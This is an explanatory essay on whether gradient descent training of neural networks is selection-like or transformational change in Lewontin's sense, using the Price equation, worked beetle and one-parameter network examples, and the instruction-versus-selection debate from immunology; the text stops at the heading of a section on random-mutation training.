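# Does gradient descent fit the transformational model of change that is wrong for evolution?

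## Two ways a group can change, and what gradient descent does

Biologists and philosophers of biology distinguish two ways a group can change over time. In transformational change, the group changes because its members do, as when a school class gets taller because each child grows. In variational change, the mix of members changes even if no member does, as when the average height in a room goes up because short people leave. Evolution by natural selection is variational. Some variants leave more offspring than others, so their share of the population grows.

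Neural networks, the programs behind nearly all current artificial intelligence, get their abilities differently. A training procedure called gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to one network so that it does its task a little better. People who write about AI still often describe training in evolutionary terms, saying that it "selects for" honesty or deceit, or "favours" one internal mechanism over another. Some arguments about the dangers of AI also start from what evolution did to humans. This vocabulary may be harmless shorthand, but it could lead to wrong predictions if it brings in assumptions that are true of evolving organisms but not of networks.

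### Giraffes, stars and houseflies

The distinction in its usual form comes from the evolutionary geneticist Richard Lewontin. Many people before Darwin thought that species change, but Lewontin (1983) argued in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* that Darwin proposed a new kind of process. Earlier theories of history had all been transformational. The French naturalist Lamarck, for example, held that giraffes' necks grew longer because each giraffe stretched towards the treetops and passed the gain on to its young. Astronomers still rightly explain the stars this way. A star enters a long stable phase, swells into a red giant, shrinks to a white dwarf and burns out, and the population of stars changes because each member goes through these stages.

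Darwin started from differences that already exist between individuals. Some types persist, others disappear, and the make-up of the species shifts even if no individual has changed. Lewontin gave a clearer example in "Darwin's Revolution", an essay of the same year in The New York Review of Books. Random mutations had left some houseflies less sensitive to the insecticide DDT than others. When people sprayed DDT widely, the sensitive flies died and the resistant ones bred, so the species became resistant although no individual fly had become more so. Lewontin contrasted this with the Harvard class of 1950, which was getting greyer and flabbier because each of its members was.

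In the fly example, the variation has to arise from causes unrelated to its effect on the fly. DDT did not cause the mutations that protect against it. The biologist Ernst Mayr (2004) explained in *What Makes Biology Unique?* that when biologists speak of chance variation, they accept that mutations have molecular causes and deny only that mutations respond to what the organism needs.

Lewontin believed that no known process outside the living world was variational in this sense. That looks too strong, since a market in which badly run firms go bankrupt changes at least partly by sorting. But the claim shows how unusual Lewontin thought Darwin's idea was, and why one should not assume that any process of gradual improvement is an example of it.

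### Two ideas inside the transformational model

Lewontin's transformational model combines two ideas, and the first can be true without the second. The first is individual change, meaning that the members of a group themselves become different. The second is internal unfolding, meaning that forces inside the members cause this change and the outside world does little more than start it.

Lewontin argued that when change unfolds from within, each stage is a precondition of the next, so there are no shortcuts and only one possible end. On this view, individuals differ because something outside blocked some of them at an early stage, as in Freud's theory, where a personality can get stuck at the oral or the anal stage. Lewontin read even Lamarck this way. Tall trees gave the giraffe an occasion to strive, and the striving caused the change.

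Mayr's version of the distinction doesn't require change to unfold from within. In an interview recorded in 1997, Web of Stories' *Three theories of evolution*, Mayr listed three basic theories: transmutationism, in which new types appear in sudden jumps; transformationism, the gradual change of a particular entity; and Darwin's variational evolution. Mayr's examples of transformationism were an egg that becomes an adult, a star that becomes another kind of star and, in a somewhat broader sense of the word, a mountain range that tectonic forces push up and erosion wears down. A mountain range doesn't develop according to an inner plan, so a thing can undergo transformational change in Mayr's sense even when outside forces cause all of the change.

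Lewontin did not think that even embryos develop by internal unfolding alone. In some strains of fruit fly, a heat shock during one particular four-hour period of development alters the pattern of veins in the wing. The same shock earlier or later does not affect the veins, though it may change something else, such as the size of the eye. The fly's development depends on its genes, its surroundings, accidents inside its cells, and the order in which things happen to it.

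The fruit fly is probably a better comparison for a neural network than the star is. A network in training receives a stream of examples from outside, and researchers have to find out by experiment how much the result depends on the order of the steps and on the network's earlier states (path dependence). Calling the change transformational doesn't settle how path-dependent it is.

### What students think evolution is

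Many people who accept evolution picture it roughly as Lamarck did. To measure this, the psychologist Andrew Shtulman tested 42 students from the Harvard Summer School, 29 in high school and 13 undergraduates, in *Qualitative differences between naïve and scientific theories of evolution* (2006). Three people with doctorates in biology also took the test, as a check on it. The students had taken 1.5 biology classes on average, and 76% said they were familiar with Darwin's theory. Shtulman asked everyone to answer according to that theory, whether or not they believed it.

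Thirty questions covered variation, inheritance, adaptation, domestication, the origin of species, and extinction, with five on each topic. An answer scored +1 if it fitted variational thinking and −1 if it fitted transformational thinking. Ambiguous written answers scored 0. Totals could run from −30 to +30.

In one question, 45 respondents considered a youth basketball team that scores more points per game this season than last, and chose the explanation most like Darwin's explanation of adaptation. About half chose the explanation that more people tried out for the same number of places, the only option in which the team improves because its members change. Another 22% chose the explanation that the returning players grew taller over the summer, 16% that any athlete gets better with more than one season of play, and 13% that the players practised harder.

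Respondents did worse on a drawing task. They got a sheet with 25 outlines of moths, five for each of five dates between 1800 and 1900, and had to shade them to show how the English peppered moth grew darker as soot covered the countryside. On the variational view, dark moths start as a minority among pale ones and gradually take over. On the transformational view, all the moths of a given date have much the same shade, which deepens from one date to the next. Only 22% of the drawings were close to the variational pattern, while 47% were close to the transformational one and the rest were ambiguous.

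The average total was −0.5, but the answers followed patterns that guessing would not explain. When Shtulman grouped the respondents by the similarity of their answers, 19 formed a consistently transformational group, with totals between −22 and −5. Eleven, including the three biologists, formed a variational group, with totals between 16 and 30. The other 15 had learned "survival of the fittest" and the rule that acquired traits are not heritable, but otherwise reasoned much like the transformational group. On the five questions of the basketball type, the transformational group chose the selection answer 0.3 times on average. Yet 12 of these 19 people agreed that natural selection is the best explanation of how species adapt, although they had a different process in mind.

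The respondents were few and all came from one summer school, so the exact percentages probably do not apply to the wider public. The consistency of individual respondents is the more robust finding. Shtulman also took it as a warning that a student can use a word like "adaptation" for years without anyone noticing whether they mean a change in who belongs to a group or a change in the members themselves.

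### Why the transformational answer is wrong for evolution

An animal's body can change during its life. A woodpecker that moves to a windy island, one of the cases in Shtulman's test, will build up stronger wing muscles. But its chicks do not inherit those muscles, just as the chicks of a bird with clipped feathers grow feathers of the usual length. So Lamarck's mechanism cannot carry improvements from one generation to the next.

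New variation is not biased towards what is useful. Another of Shtulman's questions describes woodpeckers with one-inch beaks whose only food lies an inch and a half under the bark. Although these birds need longer beaks, a chick with a longer beak than its parents is no more likely than one with a shorter beak. The species adapts only if some birds happen to have longer beaks and leave more young. If none do, it may die out. Someone who thinks that every member of a species can adjust to its circumstances should expect extinction to be rare. In line with this, 40% of respondents drew no extinct lineages when asked to arrange bacterial fossils into a family tree.

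The transformational model fails for evolution because changes acquired during life do not pass to offspring and mutations do not aim at improvement. These are facts about organisms and need not hold for everything that improves. In a neural network, a change made at one training step persists to the next, and the training procedure computes which change would help. The decisive objection to Lamarck's account of giraffes may therefore not apply to gradient descent at all.

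### Teaching readers or admitting them

The philosopher Elliott Sober, who built on Lewontin's work in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), illustrated the distinction with a classroom. Every child in a room might read at third-grade level because someone taught each of them, or because someone at the door let in only children who could already read that well. The admission rule would explain why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why Sam, one of the boys there, can read, since he could do so before he got to the door.

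Sober concluded that natural selection, like the admission rule, explains the make-up of a population but not why any individual organism has the traits it has. As Helgeson (2015) spelled out in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, the question about the individual is why this organism has the trait rather than the same organism lacking it. If selection had gone differently enough to take the trait away, other parents would have bred, and this organism would never have existed.

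The philosopher Karen Neander replied that Sober had considered only a single round of selection. A complex trait such as an eye takes many rounds, with each change building on the last. When selection makes one change common, there are many more animals in which the next could occur. Without the earlier rounds, the whole combination would almost certainly never arise. Cumulative selection therefore helps create the trait, so Neander argued that it also helps explain why an individual has it. Earlier biologists had defended selection in similar terms. *Darwin, Darwinism, and the Creativity of Natural Selection* quotes the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who called it "much more than a sieve".

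The debate continues. Helgeson doubts that Sober ever thought of selection as a mere sieve, and argues that Neander's side has a gap in its own argument. According to Helgeson, showing that selection explains why a particular organism has a trait requires saying what would make an organism in an alternative history the same organism, and nobody on Neander's side has done this. In *The negative view of natural selection*, Birch (2012) argues that Sober's supporters use a faulty test of what is relevant to an explanation, and that a better test allows selection to be relevant to individual traits.

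Most of this difficulty goes away for a single network in training, though. Helgeson notes that nobody is puzzled when a runner says they might have finished a half-marathon with more training. The runner already existed when the actual history and the one with more training diverged, so it is clear who the sentence is about. A network likewise exists before the training step that alters it, and a different example would have altered that same network differently. Its training explains why it has its traits, just as lessons explain why Sam can read.

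Sober's restriction applies again when someone picks among networks, as when an engineer trains ten and releases the best. The choice explains why the released network is a good one, but not how that network came to be good. As Neander points out, cumulative selection can build complicated things, but accumulation alone is not evidence of selection, since Sam's lessons accumulate too.

### What gradient descent does

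A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Large language models have billions or more. An input, such as a picture or a piece of text, goes in as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies these by some of the weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple operation to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The results go to the next layer, which does the same, and the last layer produces the output. The weights and the fixed layout of the layers together determine what the network does. Nobody sets the weights by hand, but they usually start at random values, which makes the untrained network useless.

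To improve it, one needs a measure of how badly it is doing. This is the loss. For a language model that is learning to predict text, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Write $\theta$ for the whole list of parameters and $L(\theta)$ for the loss. The gradient, $\nabla L(\theta)$, is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if one increased that parameter a little and left the others alone. Gradient descent moves every parameter in the opposite direction:

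$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $t$ counts the steps and $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small number that sets how far each step goes.

An example with two parameters shows how this works. Suppose a "network" predicts $y$ as $ax + b$ and has two training examples, in which $x=1$ should give 3 and $x=2$ should give 5. The loss is the average of the squared errors. If $a$ and $b$ both start at 0, the predictions are off by 3 and 5, and the loss is $(9+25)/2 = 17$. The gradient is −13 for $a$ and −8 for $b$, so raising either parameter would lower the loss, and raising $a$ would lower it more. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers the loss to about 1.7 by moving $a$ to 1.3 and $b$ to 0.8, and the next step starts from those values.

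The procedure computed a direction from the slope at the current values of $a$ and $b$, then changed both at once. It did not try out many pairs of values and keep the best.

Real training sets are too large to go through for every step, so people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. In the two-parameter case, a step based only on the first example would take both $a$ and $b$ to 0.6. A step based only on the second would take them to 2 and 1, which happen to be the correct values. The full step averages the two and takes them to 1.3 and 0.8. Chance in SGD therefore affects which examples set the direction. Once the batch is fixed, the step goes downhill on that batch, and a small enough step reduces the batch's loss, whereas a mutation has no such tendency toward improvement.

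The successive settings of one network, here (0, 0), then (1.3, 0.8) and so on, form a parameter lineage. Lewontin's distinction is between ways a group can change, so it fits awkwardly here, where only one member of the lineage exists at a time. A group of one has no proportions to shift, so anyone who wants to describe plain gradient descent as selection has to find the group somewhere else, perhaps among the parts inside the network.

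Gradient descent clearly does involve individual change. The network itself changes in the direction the task requires, and later settings inherit the change. This is very nearly how Lamarck believed giraffes changed, except that the network doesn't strive. Internal unfolding fits less well, because at every step the gradient depends partly on the network's current state and partly on the examples and the loss, which people supply from outside. In this respect a network resembles Mayr's mountain range more than Lewontin's star.

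### Questions to ask of a training procedure

In *One Long Argument*, Mayr (1991) thought that Darwin had not chosen the word "selection" well, because it suggests an agent who can foresee the future and picks out the best. In discussions of AI, the word encourages a selection framing, which describes training as a process that favours some traits, circuits or motives over rivals because of the behaviour they produce. Whether that framing is apt depends on the training procedure, and researchers use several quite different ones. Five questions help to tell them apart.

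- **What varies?** In the DDT case it was flies. In training it might be whole networks, random alterations to one network, the different answers that a network gives to the same question, or the circuits inside it (sets of parameters that do a particular job together).
- **Are there rival candidates?** Sorting needs at least two alternatives that are available together. Successive states of one thing do not count: Sam at six is not a competitor of Sam at seven.
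- **What does the procedure keep, and what does it discard?** DDT removed whole flies, and every other gene those flies carried went with them. This is one reason why a trait can spread without being useful, since a gene can travel on the same chromosome as another gene that is. A procedure that adjusts each parameter separately may not carry passengers in the same way.
- **Is the variation blind or directed?** It is blind if alterations arise without regard to their effect and a later step sorts them. It is directed if information about the effect shapes the alteration itself. A procedure can also do some of each, and an identity known as the Price equation gives a way of separating the change that comes from sorting from the change that comes from altering the members.
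- **What would a selection framing predict, and does it happen?** Someone who takes the framing literally might expect, for example, that a useful trait has to turn up by chance before training can favour it. Gradient descent can build a trait up from nothing by small steps that each lower the loss, so here the two descriptions could lead to different forecasts. Where they lead to the same one, talk of selection does little harm.

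## One network and one beetle population under the same equation

People who discuss AI on internet forums disagree about whether gradient descent is a kind of selection. One such argument took place under a post called *Optimisation*, which distinguishes two ways something can be good at producing an outcome. It may act on predictions about how to bring the outcome about, as when a hacker works out a way into a secure system, or selection may have shaped its behaviour, as when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. A table in the post classes gradient descent on Atari games as selective, along with the bacteria and with flowers that evolved together with their pollinators.

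One commenter did not see why gradient descent belonged with the other cases, in which part of a varied population dies and the survivors have more of some quality. The commenter wrote that gradient descent has "no pool of candidates" and no acceptance, rejection or real competition. Someone else answered that the two processes are roughly the same, since both work locally and with almost no foresight. One could regard gradient descent as a competition among all the small steps the network might take next, in which the step with the best local slope wins.

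Part of this disagreement is about the word "selection". The post contrasts selection with prediction, so it counts anything shaped by past results without a forecast as selection. It then warns that such things may cope badly with unfamiliar situations and need not intend the results they reliably produce. Both warnings could be true of a trained network whether or not it ever had rivals. But the claim about competing steps is more specific, and it can be checked.

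### Steps that the network never takes

The claim is partly right. Of all steps of a given small length, in any direction, the gradient step has the largest improvement as estimated from the slope at the current point, so gradient descent does take the best step of a set.

However, something can be the best of a set without having been compared with the others. A computer running gradient descent computes the slope once and moves, without listing the other steps or calculating the loss where they lead. A ball on a hillside also sets off in the steepest direction. *Natural Induction* (2024) raises the ball as a difficulty for biologists who equate adaptation with hill-climbing, because if the climbing were all that mattered, a ball rolling down a hill would be adapting too. The paper's view is that the details of the mechanism probably do matter.

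Plain gradient descent doesn't check whether a step lowers the loss. Suppose a network has a single parameter $\theta$, currently 3, and its loss is $(\theta-5)^2/2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 5$. The slope of the loss at 3 is −2. With a learning rate of 0.25, the parameter moves to 3.5 and the loss falls from 2 to about 1.1. With a learning rate of 2.5, it moves to 8 and the loss rises to 4.5. Gradient descent makes both moves in the same way. If candidate values had instead been selected by their actual loss, 3 would have been chosen over 8.

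If the steps compete on their estimated loss instead, it is hard to say what the losers are. In the DDT case, the sensitive flies existed, and someone could have counted them the day before the spraying. Nobody can count the steps a network might have taken, so there is no fact about what share of the total each kind made up, and the calculation needs those shares.

### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates change by sorting from change by alteration. Suppose a population contains several types. Type $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the population and has the trait value $z_i$. Its relative fitness $w_i$ is how fast it grows compared with the average, so the average of $w$ is 1 and the type's next share is $q_i' = w_i q_i$. The trait value of the type may also change, by an amount $\Delta z_i$. The change in the population's average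 trait is the new average minus the old one:

$$\Delta \bar z = \sum_i q_i'(z_i + \Delta z_i) - \sum_i q_i z_i$$

Collecting the terms that contain $z_i$ gives

$$\Delta \bar z = \sum_i (q_i' - q_i)\, z_i + \sum_i q_i'\,\Delta z_i$$

Now put $w_i q_i$ in place of $q_i'$. The first sum becomes the average of $(w-1)z$, and because $w$ averages 1, this is the covariance of fitness and trait. The other sum becomes the average of $w\,\Delta z$. So

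$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The covariance is the selection term. It includes only the effect of shifts in the types' shares, with each type's trait held fixed, and is positive when types with more of the trait grow faster. The average of $w\,\Delta z$ is the transmission term. It includes trait changes within the members themselves or between parents and their offspring, and gives more weight to types that grow faster.

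The derivation doesn't depend on genes or on why the changes happen. The equation is an identity and holds for any group, real or hypothetical, whose members one can follow from one time to the next. If every giraffe stretched its neck by two centimetres, passed the gain on, and left the same number of young as the others, the selection term would be zero and the transmission term would be two centimetres. The equation therefore holds for Lamarckian evolution as well as Darwinian evolution. One learns from it which of the two terms a given change falls in.

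*Price's equation made clear* therefore recommends the equation mainly as a general theory of selection, because it separates the Darwinian part of a change from the rest. The equation includes no competition for scarce resources, which many biologists have considered part of natural selection. Selection still occurs between two lineages that both grow exponentially without interfering with each other, if one grows faster. So the forum commenter who objected that gradient descent involves no competition was asking for more than selection needs. The serious objection is that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, because a covariance needs at least two types that differ.

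### Half a unit, by two routes

In a hypothetical beetle population, half the beetles have horns 2 millimetres long and half have horns 4 millimetres long, so the average is 3. The long-horned beetles leave three times as many offspring as the short-horned ones, so their relative fitnesses are 1.5 and 0.5. Offspring have the same horn length as their parents. In the next generation, a quarter of the beetles have short horns and three quarters have long ones, so the average is 3.5.

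The average of $w$ times $z$ is $(0.5 \times 2 + 1.5 \times 4)/2 = 3.5$. The covariance is this average minus the average fitness times the average trait, or $3.5 - 1 \times 3 = 0.5$. No beetle differs from its parents, so the transmission term is zero and selection accounts for the whole change.

The one-parameter network above, with its learning rate of 0.25, also goes from 3 to 3.5. Here the population has one member, whose share is 1 before and after the step. Its relative fitness is 1, and there is nothing for fitness to covary with, so the selection term is zero. The member itself changed by 0.5, so the transmission term is 0.5, as it would be for a giraffe that lengthened its neck by that amount through stretching.

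Treating the network's possible next settings as competitors can give a different answer. Suppose 2.5 and 3.5 start with a half share each, and 2.5 dies out. Their fitnesses are then 0 and 2, the covariance is 0.5, and the whole step moves into the selection term. The arithmetic is correct, but the fitnesses depend only on how many candidates we choose to imagine. With a million equally common candidates spread evenly around 3, the arithmetic would still be correct, but the winner's relative fitness would be a million. The beetles' relative fitness, by contrast, is a measurement of how many young each kind leaves.

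*Evolvable Neuronal Paths* (2011), a paper on whether something like evolution could happen in the brain, ranks search methods by how much they work like a population. The lowest rank is solitary search, such as simple hill-climbing, which keeps a single candidate solution. Next come several solitary searches side by side, then searches that compete for a shared resource, and finally searches that also pass information to each other, as natural selection does. According to the paper, processes already satisfy the Price equation at the third rank, where candidates compete. Gradient descent on one network keeps a single candidate, so it belongs in the lowest rank.

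The beetles and the network match for one step only because the numbers were chosen that way. Suppose that long-horned beetles keep leaving three times as many young as short-horned ones, that no new horn lengths arise, and that the network's learning rate and loss function stay the same.

| Step | Average horn length | Variance in horn length | Network's parameter | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
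| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 0.75 | 3.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3.80 | 0.36 | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3.93 | 0.14 | 4.16 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.98 | 0.05 | 4.37 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.89 | 0.25 |

The beetles' average rises slowly to 4 and stops, because no beetle has horns longer than that. Longer horns have to arise by mutation before selection can favour them. The network passes 4 at the third step on its way to 5 without needing a better variant to appear first, although nothing with a value above 3 existed at the start.

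### The force-metric-bias law

In spite of this, the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derived gradient descent from the Price equation, and derived it from the selection term. The law in the title is

$$\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

Here $\theta$ is a list of parameters or average traits. The force $\mathbf{f}$ is the slope of performance with respect to each of them. The metric $\mathbf{M}$ is a matrix that converts force into movement, and it can make the same force produce more movement in one direction than in another. The bias $\mathbf{b}$ covers changes that the current slope doesn't drive, such as momentum left over from earlier steps, and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is noise that averages to zero. Frank fits many methods into this form, including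 Newton's method, Bayesian updating (the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence), and Adam, an elaboration of SGD that is widely used to train neural networks.

The first part of the derivation is ordinary statistics. Plot each type's fitness against its trait and fit the best straight line. If the slope of the line is $f$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, \theta) = f \times \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

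because the scatter around a fitted line is uncorrelated with the trait. The selection term is therefore the variance times a slope. For the beetles, fitness rises by 1 between horns of 2 and horns of 4, so the slope is 0.5. The variance is 1, and the product is the same 0.5 as before. With many traits, the variance becomes a covariance matrix, which records how much each trait varies and which traits vary together. Biologists call this version the Lande equation. It supplies the $\mathbf{M}\,\mathbf{f}$ in the law, and the transmission term supplies the $\mathbf{b}$.

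Getting from a population to a single network takes two more steps. In the first, Frank lets the population cluster more and more tightly around its average, so the slope of the fitted line approaches the slope of the fitness curve at that point, which is the gradient. This step is fine, but it also shrinks the variance. Beetles with horns of 2.9 and 3.1 have a variance of 0.01, so with the same slope their average would move by only 0.005, and if all the beetles were identical it wouldn't move at all.

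Frank therefore replaces the covariance matrix with a metric from another source. The justification is that a covariance matrix already works as a metric, a rule for measuring distances and so for how far to go in each direction. Given $\mathbf{M}$ and $\mathbf{f}$, the shares of the different types add nothing to the prediction of the step, so one can keep the formula and obtain $\mathbf{M}$ another way. In gradient descent $\mathbf{M}$ is $\eta\mathbf{I}$, the learning rate times the identity matrix, which multiplies the force on every parameter by the same number. For the small network, the force is 2 (the loss gradient with its sign flipped, because performance improves as the loss falls) and the learning rate is 0.25, so the step is again 0.5.

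The same formula describes both steps, as $1 \times 0.5$ for the beetles and $0.25 \times 2$ for the network. The 1 is how much the beetles differ from each other, which anyone could check by measuring them, while the 0.25 is a setting that someone chose.

Frank counts gradient descent as force, even though the Price equation put the network's step in the transmission term, which became the bias. The two terms now divide change differently. In a population, $\mathbf{M}\,\mathbf{f}$ is change through shifting shares and $\mathbf{b}$ is change in the members. For a single network, $\mathbf{M}\,\mathbf{f}$ is change driven by the slope of performance and $\mathbf{b}$ is all other change.

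Weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every parameter a little towards zero, makes the shift in definition visible. With a decay strength of 0.1, the small network moves to 3.425 instead of 3.5. Under the force-metric-bias law, this change of 0.425 consists of +0.5 of force and −0.075 of bias. Under the Price equation, applied to the one network that exists, all of it is transmission. Both descriptions are correct, but the claim that gradient descent belongs in "the selection part" of the equation relies on a new definition of that part.

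### How much the shared formula unifies

There is a good case for taking the law seriously, because the product of a slope and a metric recurs for a reason, and understanding one instance makes the others easier to understand. Suppose one wants the most improvement from a step, subject to a penalty on distance that is larger in directions where the performance surface bends sharply. The best step is then the slope times the inverse of the curvature, which is what Newton's method computes. Natural selection arrives at something of the same form, because a trait that hardly varies has a narrow, sharply peaked distribution, and its average can hardly move.

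The law also shows that evolution follows gradients, contrary to a common belief. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, points out that quantitative genetics has used gradients since Ronald Fisher's work in 1930, and that the Lande equation is a formula for gradient ascent. A population has members on both sides of its average, and the difference in how many young they leave gives an estimate of the slope, whereas a computer uses calculus to find the slope at a single point. A commenter under *Optimisation* made a related point about the replicator equation, in which each variant's share grows in proportion to its share times its advantage over the average. In some models this is also a gradient flow. The list of shares moves uphill, so an evolving population, viewed coarsely enough, looks like one thing that changes step by step.

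The case against starts from Frank's open statement that the law is a way of writing change down, not a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. A cooling cup of tea and a lump of radium both follow an exponential curve, but through different mechanisms. Grimmer calls the unification genuine but "taxonomic rather than generative". One can sort an optimiser's parts under $\mathbf{M}$, $\mathbf{f}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$, but this doesn't show what kind of reproduction, mutation or mortality would produce that optimiser, or whether any could.

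Grimmer tried to supply the missing mechanism, which makes it possible to see what it would take for SGD to be evolution. The starting point is an asexual population with blind mutations, in which fitness doesn't depend on what others in the population are like. Within it, one follows a small cloud of similar individuals. The centre of the cloud moves by its variance times the slope of the logarithm of fitness, so the variance plays the part of the learning rate. Mutation widens the cloud in every generation. To keep it small, one has to narrow attention repeatedly to a random part of it, and the centre of that part will be a little off to one side. These random offsets are genetic drift, and their size is not a free choice:

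$$\mathbf{W} = \mu^2\mathbf{I} - (\mathbf{V}_{\text{next}} - \mathbf{V}_{\text{now}})$$

$\mathbf{W}$ is the covariance of the drift, $\mu^2$ is the variance that mutation adds in one generation, and $\mathbf{V}$ is the covariance of the cloud. If the cloud stays the same size, the variance of the drift must exactly equal the variance that mutation adds. The randomness of training batches corresponds to an environment that differs from one generation to the next, and it doesn't count towards the variance of the drift.

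SGD therefore simulates this kind of evolution faithfully once the right noise is added, but engineers ordinarily run it without that noise. Adam would need both the noise and a change to its momentum term. Even with the noise, the parameters represent only the centre of an imagined population, so SGD can calculate what would happen to a population, but there is no actual population in the computer.

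Grimmer also considers a lineage that begins with one individual. The average doesn't change in the first generation, since there is no variation for selection to act on. In the next it moves by $\mu^2$ times the slope, then by $2\mu^2$ times the slope, and so on as mutations accumulate. Gradient descent also starts from a single point, but its first step is full-sized.

Frank could reply that SGD is more like a population than it seems. It averages the gradients of many training examples, and when the slope is weak, the noise from small batches makes the parameters wander over a whole region, so the settings visited over time form something like a population. The parameters do wander, and describing the settings as a distribution may help predict where a training run will linger. But the settings never exist at the same time, and none of them reproduces. The examples in a batch don't compete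 either. In the earlier two-parameter case, the actual step was the average of the steps that the two examples would have produced separately, whereas competition would have selected one of those steps.

The differences matter most for forecasts of more than one step. In a population, $\mathbf{M}$ is part of what evolves. Selection uses up variation, as the table of beetles shows, so the population moves more slowly even if the slope stays steep. A trait that has no variation to begin with does not respond to selection. In *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*, a chapter of the 1995 book *Without Miracles*, the educational psychologist Gary Cziko gives the example of cattle breeders, who had greatly raised milk yields but, despite repeated attempts, had not produced cattle that reliably bear more daughters than sons. This suggests that the sex ratio has no heritable variation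 for selection to act on.

In plain gradient descent, $\mathbf{M}$ is the learning rate, and every parameter with a nonzero slope moves. Parameters can still get stuck, but for another reason. If a unit in a network replaces negative sums with zero, and its sum is negative for every training example, then small changes to its incoming weights don't change its output, so the slope is zero and the weights don't move. An engineer would have to change the slope to free them. A breeder's remedy would be to add variety among networks, but here there is only one network.

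The unification therefore holds for the form of a single step, and someone designing a new optimiser may find it very useful. But it only weakly supports the claim that training selects for something, because the formula fits equally well where nothing is selected.

### Which parts of the transformational model fit

Of the two ideas in Lewontin's transformational model, individual change fits plain gradient descent. The Price equation supports this, because the whole step appears in it as change in the population's only member, the network.

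Internal unfolding fits gradient descent badly. If the small network's training data is changed so that the loss is lowest at 1 instead of 5, the same network with the same parameter moves to 2.5 instead of 3.5. The network also doesn't have to go through fixed stages. With a learning rate of 1, it jumps from 3 to 5 without passing through the values between. Such jumps don't work in large networks, because the slope changes after every small move, and some abilities may well have to come before others.

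The starting point still matters. At 4.5 the slope is only −0.5, so the same data would change a network that started there much less, but the target would still come from outside the network.

The term "transformational" covers both change directed from within and change directed from outside. Immunologists once had one term for change directed from outside and another for selection.

### Instruction and selection

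When a foreign substance, or antigen, enters the body, the body produces antibodies that fit it, even if the substance is artificial and no ancestor ever met it. In the mid-twentieth century there were two kinds of theory about how this happens, which Lederberg (1959), in *Genes and Antibodies*, called instructive and elective. In an instructive theory, the antigen conveys the instructions for the antibody's shape, roughly as a mould shapes what sets inside it. In an elective theory, the organism already has the information for making the antibody, and the antigen only triggers production of the one that fits.

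The Danish immunologist Niels Jerne argued for selection. *The Immune System*, another chapter of *Without Miracles*, quotes his claim that an animal can't be stimulated to make a specific antibody unless it had already made some of that kind before the antigen arrived. In a later passage from 1967, which Cziko reprints, Jerne observed that wherever something in biology looked like learning, people first proposed an instructive theory and later had to replace it with a selective one. This had happened with the origin of species, drug resistance in bacteria, certain enzymes, and then antibodies. Jerne wondered whether the brain would be next and suggested that "perhaps learning is not learning either".

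Jerne's test for antibodies, whether the successful form existed before the thing it fits came along, works well on other cases. Beetles with horns of 4 already existed, and so did flies that could survive DDT. The parameter value 3.5 did not exist until the slope of the loss produced it, and neither did the later values on the way to 5. By this test, gradient descent is instruction. The neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux, whom Cziko also quotes, described selection as having two steps, generating variants and then sorting them, and instruction as having one, shaping the thing directly like a sculptor working clay. Gradient descent fits his description of instruction because it changes the parameter directly, without first generating variants.

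Jerne's pattern seems a weak reason to expect that gradient descent, too, will turn out to be selection underneath. In each of Jerne's cases, nobody knew the mechanism, and the instructive theory was a guess that later evidence overturned. The mechanism of gradient descent is known, because people wrote its update rule. That rule may still make circuits inside a network grow at each other's expense, but this wouldn't change what it does to the network as a whole.

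Cziko mainly objects that instructive theories don't explain where the cleverness comes from. Lamarck could not say why exercise makes a muscle stronger rather than weaker, or how the gain would reach the next generation. We can answer the same questions about a network from its update rule. The cleverness comes from the people who chose the loss, gathered the data and worked out how to compute the derivative.

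Cziko accepted that some neural networks learn without blind variation and selection, but thought this confined them to their "innate" architecture, the fixed layout of layers and connections, which researchers then had to revise by trial and error. Much engineering still works this way, and choosing among architectures is selection in the full sense. The suggestion that a fixed architecture would badly limit networks is less convincing now, because large language models learn a very wide range of tasks without changing their layout during training.

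Teachers of machine learning use the same pair of words for a narrower contrast. The lecture slides *Evaluative Feedback Week #2* distinguish learning by selection, which searches among actions, from learning by instruction, which searches among weights. In learning by instruction, the feedback is the correct answer, whatever the learner did, while in learning by selection the learner tries an action and finds out only how good it was. A network that learns from labelled examples gets instruction in this sense. A program that learns an Atari game from its score has to try out moves, so Atari is an awkward example for a question about gradient descent by itself.

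"Instruction" can also mislead if it suggests that the data contain the finished network, as a mould contains the shape of the thing it makes. A training example gives only the right output for one input, and in a large network many different parameter settings would produce that output. The gradient converts the output error into a direction for changing the parameters from their current values. Two networks with different starting values can therefore train on identical examples and end up with different parameters.

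The most accurate description of one network under plain gradient descent is therefore transformational change under instruction from outside. Nothing in the process corresponds to the flies that died. This description applies only to the update rule, and engineers often surround that rule with procedures that generate alternatives and discard some of them.

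## Training by random changes instead of gradients

An engineer can train a network without gradients by changing all its weights at random, checking the effect on the loss, and keeping or undoing the change. This is much closer to natural selection than gradient descent is, because the changes are blind and a test sorts them afterwards. But if the changes are small, they move the weights on average exactly as gradient descent would. If that made the two procedures interchangeable, the difference between sorting random changes and altering the weights directly would hardly matter for predicting what a trained network is like.

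### Mutate, then accept or reject

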